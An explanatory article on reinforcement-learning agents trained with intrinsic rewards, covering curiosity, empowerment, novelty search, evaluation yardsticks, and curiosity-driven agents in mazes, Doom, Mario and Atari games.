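# What agents trained without an external reward end up doing

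## What it means to train an agent without an external reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. In most applications the reward measures success at a task someone wants done, such as points in a game or distance walked. Since about 1990, a smaller line of research has replaced this reward with one that the agent computes from its own experience, such as how badly it predicted what just happened. Researchers hope that an agent with no task will still pick up knowledge and skills, as infants seem to do in play, and that these will be useful later.

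### The loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the standard setup in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and observes the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing that rule.

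One example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The robot distinguishes two battery levels, high and low. At either level it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and a reward of −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it.

The agent's training pushes it towards a high return, meaning the sum of future rewards, and usually a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less:

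G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9 and a robot with a low battery searches at once, finds a can on each of two steps and then runs flat, its return is 1 + 0.9 − (3 × 0.81) = −0.53. If it recharges first and then finds two cans, its return is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. With γ = 0, only the first step would count, so searching at once would have the higher return.

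This arithmetic doesn't refer to cans, and the designers' wishes enter it only through the reward. That is why Sutton and Barto insist that the reward should mark what the designers want and leave out hints about how to get it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture pieces and lose the game.

### Extrinsic, intrinsic and "reward-free"

An extrinsic reward is one that somebody outside the agent sets to mark success at a task. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience or its own models, without reference to a task. Barto (2012) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that the learning procedure can be the same for both.

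Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, count a reward as intrinsic if it can be computed without knowing what the agent's signals mean. A robot can compute surprise from a stream of numbers without knowing whether they stand for temperature or colour, but to compute hunger it has to know which number is the energy level. A reward that comes from inside the body is not necessarily intrinsic. Barto points out that the agent in the loop is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and that the rest of the body belongs to its environment. On this view, an animal's nervous system generates all of its reward signals, including the ones that food sets off. Oudeyer and Kaplan make the same point with a child who may do homework to avoid punishment, because good marks will lead to a dream job, or because the problems are fun. Wanting the dream job is as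 internal as enjoying the problems, but only the enjoyment is intrinsic.

The line between intrinsic and extrinsic reward is itself blurry. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues treated reward functions as things that evolution might select. They searched many reward functions for those that gave simulated agents the highest fitness, defined by a separate measure, across a range of environments. The search found rewards of both kinds, and they concluded that no hard and fast feature separates the two, which differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour affects fitness. An intrinsic reward may refer to no task at all and still be selected because it tends to increase fitness.

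"Reward-free" normally means "no task reward", and the agent may still maximise a reward of another kind. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the term describes a formal setting with two phases. The agent first explores the environment for a fixed number of episodes without collecting rewards. It then receives a reward function, which an adversary may have designed, and must work out a near-optimal policy from the data it has already gathered. The first phase therefore has to cover every significant combination of state and action often enough for any reward function, so something must steer the agent while it explores. During this phase, the algorithm in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses what the paper calls an "exploration-driven reward function", which it recomputes in every episode. The exception is an agent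 that acts at random, which many studies include as a baseline and which maximises nothing.

### Two quantities from information theory

Many intrinsic rewards are built from entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before it occurs. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits (natural logarithms give nats). A fair choice between two outcomes has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among ten equally likely outcomes has about 3.32 bits (Belikov, 2026, in the tutorial *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*). A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "heads" is usually right.

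Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X) is the entropy of X and H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once Y is known. Belikov's example is an agent in the central cell of a small grid that moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. Before the move, the next cell has 2 bits of entropy. The action determines the next cell, so the mutual information between them is also 2 bits. If the agent instead moves in a random direction regardless of the action it chooses, the next cell still has 2 bits of entropy, but knowing the action removes none of it, so the mutual information is zero. A reward for the entropy of the next cell would therefore be the same in both cases, even though the agent controls its movement only in the first.

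### Three families of intrinsic reward

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 intrinsic rewards and sorts them into three families. Curiosity rewards are high when the agent's model of the world makes errors, is uncertain or is improving. Entropy rewards, which many researchers call novelty rewards, are high in situations the agent has seldom visited. Competence rewards are high when the agent's choices lead reliably to distinguishable outcomes. They include empowerment, the greatest mutual information possible between an agent's actions and the states that follow, and skill discovery, which trains one policy to produce many different behaviours.

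Keller and colleagues present the grouping as a convenience, and some methods combine mechanisms from more than one family. But the grouping also overlies a real disagreement about what such rewards are for. Barto contrasts Jürgen Schmidhuber's view, that intrinsic motivation exists to improve an agent's predictions, with his own view that control comes first and prediction is useful because it serves control. He notes that we can't change the weather, but we use the forecast to decide whether to have a picnic. Barto left the question open in 2012.

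### Four yardsticks

An agent with a task is easy to grade, but when there is no task, someone has to decide afterwards what counts as doing well. *Evaluating Agents without Rewards* (Matusch, Ba and Hafner, 2020) describes this as an open research problem. Most evaluations use four kinds of measure.

One way to evaluate an agent trained without an external reward is to use a task score that it never saw. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari video games, and used the game score only for evaluation. A high score shows that the agent's behaviour coincided with something the game's makers had decided to reward, but it can't show that the same will happen in other environments. Burda and colleagues call the score a proxy, since a game's points could be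 arbitrary. Matusch and colleagues add that it suits a game like Super Mario Bros., where there is one way to go, but may fail where many tasks are possible.

Their data support this. They recorded up to seven agents in each of three Atari games and in Minecraft, and computed how well three intrinsic measures correlated with the task reward. Across all four environments, the correlations were moderate, at 0.54 for the entropy of the agent's visual input, 0.49 for information gain and 0.41 for empowerment. Within single games, they ranged from 0.48 to 0.91 in Breakout and from 0.00 to 0.19 in Montezuma's Revenge. Seven agents are too few to make any single game's figures reliable, but the spread suggests that how well the measures track the task reward depends heavily on the game.

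Another approach is to measure how much of the world the agent reaches, such as the number of rooms entered, the share of the map covered, or the number of distinct states visited. These measures are easy to interpret when a map already exists. They show whether an agent gets around, which matters because an agent that never leaves the first room can't do much that is useful. They don't show whether it learned anything worthwhile. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) constructs a case where wide coverage and worthwhile learning do not go together.

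Their imaginary machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At start-up the agent makes one permanent choice. It can either inspect, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves the display off, or play, which keeps the display active. The active display answers button presses with digits and randomly chosen colours according to a known rule. The agent observes the alarm signal either way. Inspecting gives up nothing of substance, because the agent could imitate the display by tossing coins. But if it plays, it can never make up for the missing answer, because however long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later or might never ring.

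Viteri and colleagues proved that several standard rewards nevertheless favour playing. A reward for rarely seen observations does so whenever the scoring period is finite and at least 64 steps long. A reward for surprising observations does so at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, and so does empowerment, because the buttons keep changing the digit. These results describe the best possible policy under each reward, not what a learning algorithm would find in practice. A reward for total undiscounted information gain does favour the better explorer when the set of possible worlds is finite and the agent rules none of them out in advance. Still, the example shows that varied experience doesn't prove an agent has gained useful knowledge. It also leaves out people's preferences, such as a building manager's for the inspection or, quite possibly, a bored child's for the display.

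A third test gives the agent a task after its reward-free training and measures how fast it learns. This downstream task comes closest to measuring whether the training was useful. Keller and colleagues ran one such experiment in Craftax Classic, a version of the Minecraft-like game Crafter, in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. Their best agent explored for 5 million steps with an intrinsic reward, then practised the task for 500,000 steps, keeping its learned model of the game and its recorded experience. It scored 15.8, while an agent that started from scratch scored 5.9 after the same amount of task practice. The agent that started from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

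That is a large saving in task practice, though the agent took 5 million exploratory steps to save 2.6 million practice steps. Exploring first is still worthwhile if it uses few resources or if many later tasks draw on the same exploration, which is why Barto argues for judging such agents over whole collections of tasks. Researchers have to know the domain to choose those tasks well, and a good result shows only that the agent is useful for the purposes those tasks cover. Keller and colleagues found no single intrinsic reward that was best across environments.

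Finally, researchers ask how closely the agents resemble people or animals. Matusch and colleagues shrank each game image to a coarse 8-by-8 grid, pooled the distinct images seen by human players and an agent, and measured the share that both had seen. This overlap had a correlation of 0.89 with input entropy and 0.67 with task reward. Agents that saw more varied images thus tended to overlap more with people, but the overlap was at most about 3.5 per cent for any agent in any game. It was small partly because each Atari agent contributed 100 million frames and the human players about 250,000 per game. The measure also ignores the actions taken, and Matusch and colleagues did not know what instructions the human players had received.

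Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, addressed the last problem by recruiting their own players. Adults and children played Crafter for up to 20 minutes with no stated objective and no visible score. People who got further in the game also had higher entropy and empowerment, but information gain showed no such link. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, where information gain correlated with human similarity at 0.79. However, the earlier study compared agents with people, while this one compared people with one another. The two studies also compute information gain differently, and in Lidayan and colleagues' version a player can get a high value by trying many actions that do nothing.

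In their comparison with machines, the intrinsically motivated agents scored below adults on all five exploration measures, and below an agent with an extrinsic reward tailored to the game on most of them. Four of the five measures count achievements that the game's designer had listed, so they already reflect the designer's idea of what is worth doing. Resemblance to human behaviour can suggest which drives people have, and Keller and colleagues point to related work in which a novelty reward reproduced the exploratory behaviour of zebrafish. But resemblance is also weak evidence that an agent's behaviour is valuable, because people spend a good deal of their free time on things that are of no use to anyone else, and an agent could copy those faithfully.

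### Where the value comes from

A good result on any of these measures doesn't establish what caused it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity and the game score often agree because game designers are skilled at laying out challenges that lead a player onward. If so, an agent that follows its curiosity through such a game is benefiting from the designers' work.

Experimenters can also give the agent information about the task by accident. Simulators commonly signal when an episode has ended, and in Breakout a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to produce a high score, even without a curiosity reward. Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal for that reason. Someone must still decide what the agent observes, which actions it has and which intrinsic reward it maximises. When such an agent does something that people value, the behaviour may therefore come from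 the intrinsic reward, the environment or other choices its designers made.

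## 1990 to 2011: the first agents rewarded for surprise, control and novelty

### Schmidhuber's curious controllers

Around 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber at the Technical University of Munich was working on control programs that learn a world model, which predicts what the program will observe after each action. Designers usually collected training data for such a model by having the program act at random. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) objected that this wastes time, because random search keeps returning to places that the model already predicts well and spends time in places where the model has little prospect of improving.

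The 1990 design let the program choose its own training data. One neural network, the controller, selected actions, and a second, the model, predicted the next observation. The controller's reward was proportional to the model's prediction error, an arrangement now known as prediction-error curiosity. Training therefore set the two networks against each other, pushing the model to reduce its errors and the controller to find situations that produced them. Once the model had learned to predict a situation, the reward there disappeared and the controller moved on, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

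In this scheme, surprise was only a means to an accurate model. Schmidhuber wrote in *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006) that such a model may later help an agent find external rewards, and that the early experiments had shown curiosity speeding this up. The paper assumes that building a world model is worthwhile and sets aside the worry that "curiosity may kill the cat".

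The 1990 design also assumed that a large error means the model is about to learn something. By 1991, Schmidhuber had pointed out that this is false wherever the environment is partly random. The model's error there never goes away, so the controller keeps being rewarded for returning. A pattern that is regular but too complicated for the model to learn causes the same problem.

The 1991 controller therefore earned its reward from changes in the model's estimated reliability, an early form of what researchers now call learning progress. Schmidhuber tested it in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and some deterministic. The test counted only the model's errors on the deterministic reactions, and these fell up to ten times faster than with random search. The curious agent had found the states where its model could still improve and concentrated on them. But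 the test didn't compare it with the 1990 controller, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from correcting the reward.

### Empowerment: a reward for having options

In 2005, *Empowerment*, by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a reward for control instead of prediction. They observed that very different goals all give an agent more options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more things to do. Players of the board game Othello had likewise found that the number of moves open to them was a good guide to how well they were doing. Klyubin and his colleagues wanted a single measure of such options that would apply to any agent with sensors and some means of acting.

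They borrowed it from the theory of communication. Engineers rate a telephone line by its capacity, which is the most information that can get through it, on average, if the sender uses it in the best possible way. Klyubin and colleagues treated an agent as sending a message to itself. Its actions are the message, its later sensor reading is what arrives, and the world in between is the line. Empowerment is the capacity of that line:

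E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current state, A is the action, S′ is the next sensor reading, and I is the mutual information between the last two. The maximum runs over every possible way of choosing actions, that is, over all probability distributions p(a). The n-step version replaces the single action with a sequence and looks at the sensor n steps later:

Eₙ(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

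Only the final reading counts in this version, so two routes to the same place count as one unless the agent can tell afterwards which it took.

Because empowerment is defined as a maximum, it also describes what an agent could do from a state, regardless of what it then does. Researchers still use the 2005 definition in much this form, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states explicitly that the maximising policy is used to score the state, not to predict behaviour. An agent can sit still in a highly empowered state, and if empowerment is its reward, that may well be the best thing it can do.

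Suppose an agent on a small grid has five actions, moving in each of four directions or staying put, and its sensor reports its position.

- In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different cells, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.
- In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and leave the agent where it is, just as staying put does. Three distinct outcomes remain, and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.
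- On ice where the agent slides in a random direction whatever it does, its empowerment is 0, however many cells it might slide to.

The corner also shows why the definition needs a maximum. If the agent picks its five actions equally often, it stays in the corner three times in five, and the mutual information is 1.37 bits. The mutual information reaches its maximum of 1.58 bits when the agent makes each of the two open moves a third of the time and divides the last third among the three actions that leave it in place.

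When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. On an endless open grid, the agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, which makes 13 cells after two steps and 61 after five. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of the options adds one bit, so going from one exit to two adds as much empowerment as going from 50 to 100.

The empowerment calculation uses the agent's actions, its sensor readings and the way the world connects the two, with no task and no states marked as good or bad. The result depends on what the sensor reports. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv showed this in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* by placing a box on the open grid. With no box, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. A box that cannot move blocks some paths, and empowerment near it falls to as little as 5.86 bits, or 58 reachable cells.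 If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can reach about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can push the box but not see it, the box does not change empowerment.

The formula picked out the pushable box as an interesting place without containing any information about boxes, but only because someone had given the agent a sensor for them. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit in its mathematics, with a matrix that selects which components of the state the agent seeks to control.

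### What high empowerment looked like

In an early experiment, Klyubin and colleagues computed the empowerment of every cell in a 10-by-10 maze, without running an agent through it. For one step ahead, empowerment ranged from 1 bit in dead ends, where an agent can only stay or go back, to 2.32 bits in cells open on all four sides. For ten steps ahead, it ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and an agent starting from the highest-scoring cells could reach about 85 of the 100 cells. Cells with high empowerment also tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze. An agent that moved toward higher empowerment would leave the dead ends and settle somewhere central.

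That is a sensible place to wait for instructions, and Klyubin and colleagues summed up the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". They also noted that centrality and empowerment would no longer match if the maze contained a predator. Once an agent is eaten, all its actions have the same effect, so its empowerment drops to zero. An agent that looked far enough ahead would therefore avoid the predator without a separate penalty for dying.

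A second set of experiments kept the agent's starting position fixed and evolved its body. The agent lived on a grid around a source that emitted a signal, and its sensor detected which of several nearby points had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm selected sensors for high four-step empowerment, with a tiny penalty for each extra sampling point. Close to the source, the evolved sensors captured the agent's approximate position relative to it. Further away, where four steps hardly change the signal, they captured only the source's direction. Other experiments fixed the sensor and evolved the set of possible moves. Four moves were enough for complete control near the source, and evolution cut the set to two or three further out.

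These bodies suited their surroundings only in the sense that their sensors and actions suited each other. Klyubin and colleagues gave the example of an animal that lives in total darkness. If eyes use up resources, selection for empowerment would remove them. But if the animal can produce a flash of light that its own eyes detect, selection would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful to it.

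Polani and others later applied the principle to simulated balancing problems, where the behaviour looked much more purposeful. An agent seeking high empowerment swung a pendulum up and held it upright, although nothing in its reward referred to height. A weak motor can only rock a hanging pendulum a little, but when the pendulum is upright, a slight push decides which way it falls and how fast, so many more states are within reach. Engineers often use this task to test controllers, and the position that kept the most options open happened to be the one they would have set as the goal.

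### Why empowerment is hard to compute

In a small deterministic maze, a program can find the empowerment of a cell by counting the cells within reach. When outcomes are uncertain, it needs the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions, and then has to find the best distribution over those sequences. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, finds this distribution by repeated adjustment. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million sequences of ten. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the method as requiring too much computation for a robot that has to act while it calculates, because estimating the effect of each action takes a lot of sampling, and the algorithm then has to optimise over the results.

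The problem is harder with images. Even a picture of 10 by 10 black or white dots has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so an agent with a camera will seldom see exactly the same image twice. It can't build a table of how often each action leads to each image. It would have to learn a probability distribution over whole images instead, which is itself hard.

Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende found a way around this in 2015. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes their method as a model-free approximation of open-loop empowerment. "Model-free" means the agent doesn't first learn to predict the consequences of its actions, and "open-loop" means it chooses a sequence of actions in advance and doesn't revise it. The method is variational, meaning it replaces an unknown probability distribution with a learned approximation and works with a bound on the quantity of interest.

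The trick is to turn the question round. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can ask how well the outcome identifies the action instead of how well the action predicts the outcome:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

The agent can calculate the first term from its own policy. To estimate the second, it trains an inverse model q, which looks at the states before and after a step and guesses which action came between them. Belikov derives a reward for each single step from this:

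r = log q(a | s, s′) − log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action the agent took. In the open cell of the earlier example, an agent that picks its five actions equally often gives each a probability of 1/5. The next cell reveals the action, so a well-trained inverse model gives it a probability of 1, and the reward is 0 + 2.32 = 2.32 bits. On the ice, the inverse model can do no better than 1/5, and the average reward is 0.

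Guessing the action is usually much easier than predicting the outcome. Only one move leads from a given cell to a particular neighbour, but several neighbours might come next, and a simple model that must predict a single outcome tends to choose a point between them. However, the average reward is only a lower bound on the true mutual information, with a gap exactly equal to q's average error about the distribution of actions. The mutual information is itself lower than empowerment unless the policy chooses actions in the best proportions. A low estimate may therefore mean that the agent has little control in some place, or just that its inverse model hasn't learned that place yet.

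Looking only one step ahead takes even less computation, but it can miss control altogether. In Belikov's example, an agent presses one of two buttons, twice. Nothing visible happens after the first press. After the second, a display shows 1 if the two presses differed and 0 if they were the same. If the agent presses at random, neither press on its own carries any information about the display, but the two together determine it, so two-step empowerment is 1 bit while the one-step rewards add up to 0. Many useful actions are like the first press, such as picking up a key well before reaching the door.

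A different problem with continuous actions is that the answer can be infinite. If a motor accepts any setting and a perfect sensor can read the result to any precision, a single action can carry unlimited information. Researchers prevent this by adding noise to the sensor and limiting the strength of the actions. The answer then depends partly on how much noise they add.

These estimation methods don't change what the reward favours. Belikov warns that an agent maximising empowerment might spend its time flipping a switch with many settings, since the switch is easy to control and each setting looks different. He suggests giving the agent a limited supply of energy, so that its movements become unreliable if it neglects its battery and it has to leave the switch now and then. He has proposed this as an experiment but has not yet reported a result.

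### Three drives in one world

The rewards described so far lead to very different behaviour. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, compared three of them in a grid world with walls, deadly lava and slippery ice. The agent starts in a corner room and has to leave through a gap between walls and lava. It can then reach a larger area by a short cut across the ice or by a longer, safer route.

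One agent was rewarded for novelty, with a higher reward the less often it had visited its current state. Another was rewarded for information gain, the expected change in its model of what its actions do. A third was rewarded for one-step empowerment. Each agent ran for 10,000 steps, and Mantiuk and colleagues repeated this five times.

The agent seeking information gain discovered the most states. It also died often, because it kept trying to predict the ice perfectly and slid into the lava. In theory, this reward should fade once an agent has learned that the ice is random, but in these runs it did not fade fast enough. The empowerment agent stayed in its starting state for the whole experiment and never died.

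The set-up probably explains much of this. The agent could turn left, turn right or walk forward, and its state included the direction it faced. These three actions lead to three different states almost anywhere on solid ground, even in front of a wall, so looking one step ahead gave it no reason to prefer one cell to another. Its model of the world also began by treating all outcomes in an untried state as equally likely, which made every unfamiliar place look as uncontrollable as the ice. Looking further ahead might have drawn it out of the corner, as in the 2005 maze. But it would still have had to judge places it had never been to, a problem Klyubin and colleagues did not face because they calculated their map with full knowledge of the maze.

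An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment had the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. It explored most of the world and avoided the ice once it learned that it had no control there.

Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the comparison with an agent that learned its own description of the world from images. The empowerment agent now explored its starting room but still didn't get through the gap. In another set of simpler worlds, the novelty agent had the least varied observations and actions of any agent. Its description kept changing slightly as it learned, so familiar scenes still counted as new and it could earn reward without exploring.

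The best drive depended on the world. Where everything was predictable, the empowerment agent settled in open areas away from obstacles, and the agents trained on novelty or information gain did better on a later task. Where walls or obstacles moved at random, the information-gain agent became fixated on the movements, while the empowerment agent had to keep roaming to stay in control and did better on the later task. These worlds are small and artificial, but the pattern fits what Keller and colleagues found in their larger comparison.

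### Novelty search and the deceptive maze

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley measured novelty by comparing whole behaviours instead of counting visits to single states. They introduced their method, novelty search, in 2008, and *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) gives the fullest account of the maze experiments. Novelty search is an evolutionary algorithm, so no individual robot learns anything during its life. The algorithm uses novelty scores to select which robots to breed from and which to discard.

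In the maze experiments, each robot was a simulated vehicle with distance sensors and a small neural network that steered it. The algorithm worked as follows:

1. Let each robot in the population drive for a fixed time, and record where it ends up.
2. Measure the distance from that end point to the nearest end points of other robots, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones that were novel in their day. The average of these distances is the robot's novelty.
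3. Add sufficiently novel end points to the archive.
4. Breed the next generation from the most novel robots, with small random changes to their networks, and repeat.

Without the archive, the population could drift back and forth between the same few places, each of which would seem new again after a while.

For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with a conventional objective, which scored robots higher the closer they finished to the goal. The harder of their two main mazes was deceptive, meaning that improving this score led away from a solution. Some dead ends came close to the goal but were walled off from it, and the real route first led away. A robot that set out along the real route would finish further from the goal than one stuck in a dead end, so the algorithm discarded it.

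Novelty search solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal solved it in 3 of 40. Once several robots have finished in a dead end, another that finishes there scores low for novelty, and a robot that stops halfway along the real route scores higher even though it is further from the goal. The gap was smaller in the easier, less deceptive maze, where novelty search needed about 18,000 robots on average and the goal-based search needed about 56,000.

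This is striking evidence that a plausible objective can be worse than none. But novelty search still relied on human guidance, because Lehman and Stanley chose what counted as a new behaviour. They recorded the robot's final position, and the task was to reach a particular position, so novelty and success were measured in the same two dimensions. The maze was also closed, so a search that keeps producing new end points has to spread through it and will sooner or later reach the goal.

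Novelty search could have failed with a different measure of novelty. If novelty had meant new patterns of wheel speeds, a robot could have kept producing them for ever in the first corridor. If it had meant new paths, with every wiggle counted, there would have been far more behaviours to explore, and many of the new ones would have ended in the same dead end. Lehman and Stanley tested a similar problem by opening the maze's outer wall, so that robots could drive out into empty space. The robots then had endless new places to finish, nearly all of them useless. Novelty search failed in the great majority of runs and did not do significantly better than the conventional search.

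The experimenters also knew where the goal was and stopped the search when a robot reached it. Novelty search itself scores a robot that solves the maze by the same rule as any other, and would otherwise keep looking for robots that finish somewhere else.

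## 2017 to 2020: curious agents play video games without seeing the score

Most early curious agents were trained in environments with few enough states to list. A video game shows an agent thousands of pixels at every step, most of them irrelevant to what it should do next. By 2016, neural networks could learn many Atari games directly from the screen if they received the score as a reward. Over the next four years, researchers trained similar networks without the score, rewarding them only for curiosity or novelty.

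### The curiosity module

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with predicting pixels using the example of an agent watching leaves in a breeze. The agent can't model the breeze, so it can't predict where each leaf will be, and its prediction error stays high. If that error is its reward, it will keep watching the leaves. In 1991 Schmidhuber had proposed rewarding learning progress instead, but Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. They kept prediction error as the reward and changed what the agent had to predict.

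Their starting point was that an image can change for different reasons. The agent may have caused the change. Something it can't control but that affects it, such as a car with another driver, may have caused it. Or the change may have nothing to do with the agent, like the movement of the leaves. They wanted a description of the image that kept the agent's own effects and the car, and left out the leaves. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns its description while the agent plays. Each step of play works like this:

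1. An encoder network turns the image before the action and the image after it into two lists of 288 numbers. These numbers are the features, written φ(s) and φ(s′).
2. An inverse model looks at both lists and guesses which action a came between them. Training corrects the inverse model and the encoder together, so the encoder learns to keep whatever helps to identify the action.
3. A forward model takes φ(s) and the action, and predicts φ(s′).
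4. The agent's reward is the squared distance between the predicted features φ̂(s′) and the actual ones:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The constant η scales the reward. Suppose there were only two features, and the forward model predicted (0.2, 0.7) when the actual values were (0.5, 0.3). The squared distance would be 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, and the reward would be half of that times η, or 0.125η. The forward model also trains on this example, so the same event will produce a smaller reward next time.

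The inverse model predicts the agent's action, like the one that researchers use to estimate empowerment. A good prediction raises the reward in empowerment methods, but here the prediction only shapes the features, and the reward comes from the forward model's errors.

The leaves should drop out of the features because their position doesn't help predict which button the agent pressed. In one test, Pathak and colleagues covered 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. The agent still learned to reach a target that carried an extrinsic reward, while a version that predicted raw pixels struggled. They also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and no agent trained that way reached the target, so the curiosity module was doing more than adding noise to the agent's behaviour.

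However, features learned from actions might leave out the car as well as the leaves, since the car's position may reveal just as little about the button. Burda and colleagues later listed this as a possible weakness, since such features may miss important things that the agent can't immediately affect.

### Doom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues first tested their curious agent without any extrinsic reward in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms, built from the game Doom. It learned to walk along corridors and through doorways, and it often reached the furthest rooms, more than 250 steps from its starting point by the shortest route. An agent acting at random often got stuck against a wall. The evidence is only three sample maps from the curious agent and two from the random one, so it shows a clear difference in behaviour but not the average size of that difference.

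In Super Mario Bros., the agent crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, although it was not explicitly rewarded for either. Pathak and colleagues suggested that an agent that keeps dying sees only a small part of the game, which soon becomes predictable, so it has to survive to find anything surprising.

The agent never got past a pit 38 per cent of the way through the level. Jumping over it takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that has never landed on the far side has made no prediction errors there, so its reward doesn't indicate that there is anything to find.

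Pathak and colleagues then moved the agent to later levels, where it again had only curiosity as a reward. They measured the average distance it covered:

| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 32 | 319 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 98 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 400 | 12 |
| New level only, longer training (3.5 million on Level 2, 5 million on Level 3) | 456 | 42 |

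The agent did badly on Level 2 at first, probably because the level is dark and looks quite different from Level 1. After some practice, it did slightly better than an agent that had trained longer on Level 2 alone. Level 3 looks like Level 1, and the agent did well there immediately, but further practice made it worse. It reached a point it couldn't pass, and because it could already predict nearly everything before that point, its reward dropped almost to zero. Its policy then slowly deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compared to boredom.

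This is a drawback for anyone hoping to use such an agent. The agent reached Level 3 with a working skill, then lost it because using it no longer brought a reward. To preserve what the agent had learned, someone would have to stop the training at the right moment or add another reward. Pathak and colleagues tried adding a reward in the Doom maze. An agent that had practised on one map with curiosity alone, and then received an extrinsic reward for finding a target on a new map, learned faster than a curious agent that started on the new map.

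### Fifty-four environments

Two games are too few to show whether curiosity generally leads to good play. Burda and colleagues studied 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated physics tasks, a two-player version of Pong and two mazes, one of which contained a television to test the effect of randomness.

Burda and colleagues also compared several ways of describing the image to the forward model. Raw pixels worked badly everywhere. The features of Pathak's module, learned by guessing the action, worked well. So did random features, which come from a network whose random starting weights are never trained. Such a network still produces different numbers for different images, and its fixed weights give the forward model a stable target to learn. Random features were nearly as good as learned ones in the Atari games, but when the researchers moved an agent between Mario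 levels with different colour schemes, only the learned features helped it on the new level.

Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal because it can reveal part of the task. Learning algorithms normally count no rewards after a game ends. The curiosity reward, squared prediction error, is never negative, so ending the game can only reduce the agent's return. If each step brings a reward of 1 and the discount rate is 0.99, playing for ever has a return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, while the return after the game ends is 0. The agent would therefore learn to stay alive even if its reward had nothing to do with curiosity, and if the rewards were negative, it would learn to die as quickly as possible.

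Without the signal that a game has ended, the return also counts rewards from the next game, so death is an event like any other. The agents still tended to avoid dying, because it took them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well.

The curious agent outscored a random agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games with learned features and in 70 per cent with random features. For most of the training period, the figures were about 71 and 67 per cent. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score. In others, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they did worse than random play.

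Breakout shows how an agent can score highly without seeing the score. The player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, and each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. Each game starts with the complete wall, which the agent has seen many times. As bricks disappear, the remaining pattern becomes more complicated and the forward model makes more mistakes, so the agent earns curiosity reward by breaking bricks. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the complete wall, which the model predicts well, so the agent also has a reason to keep the ball in play.

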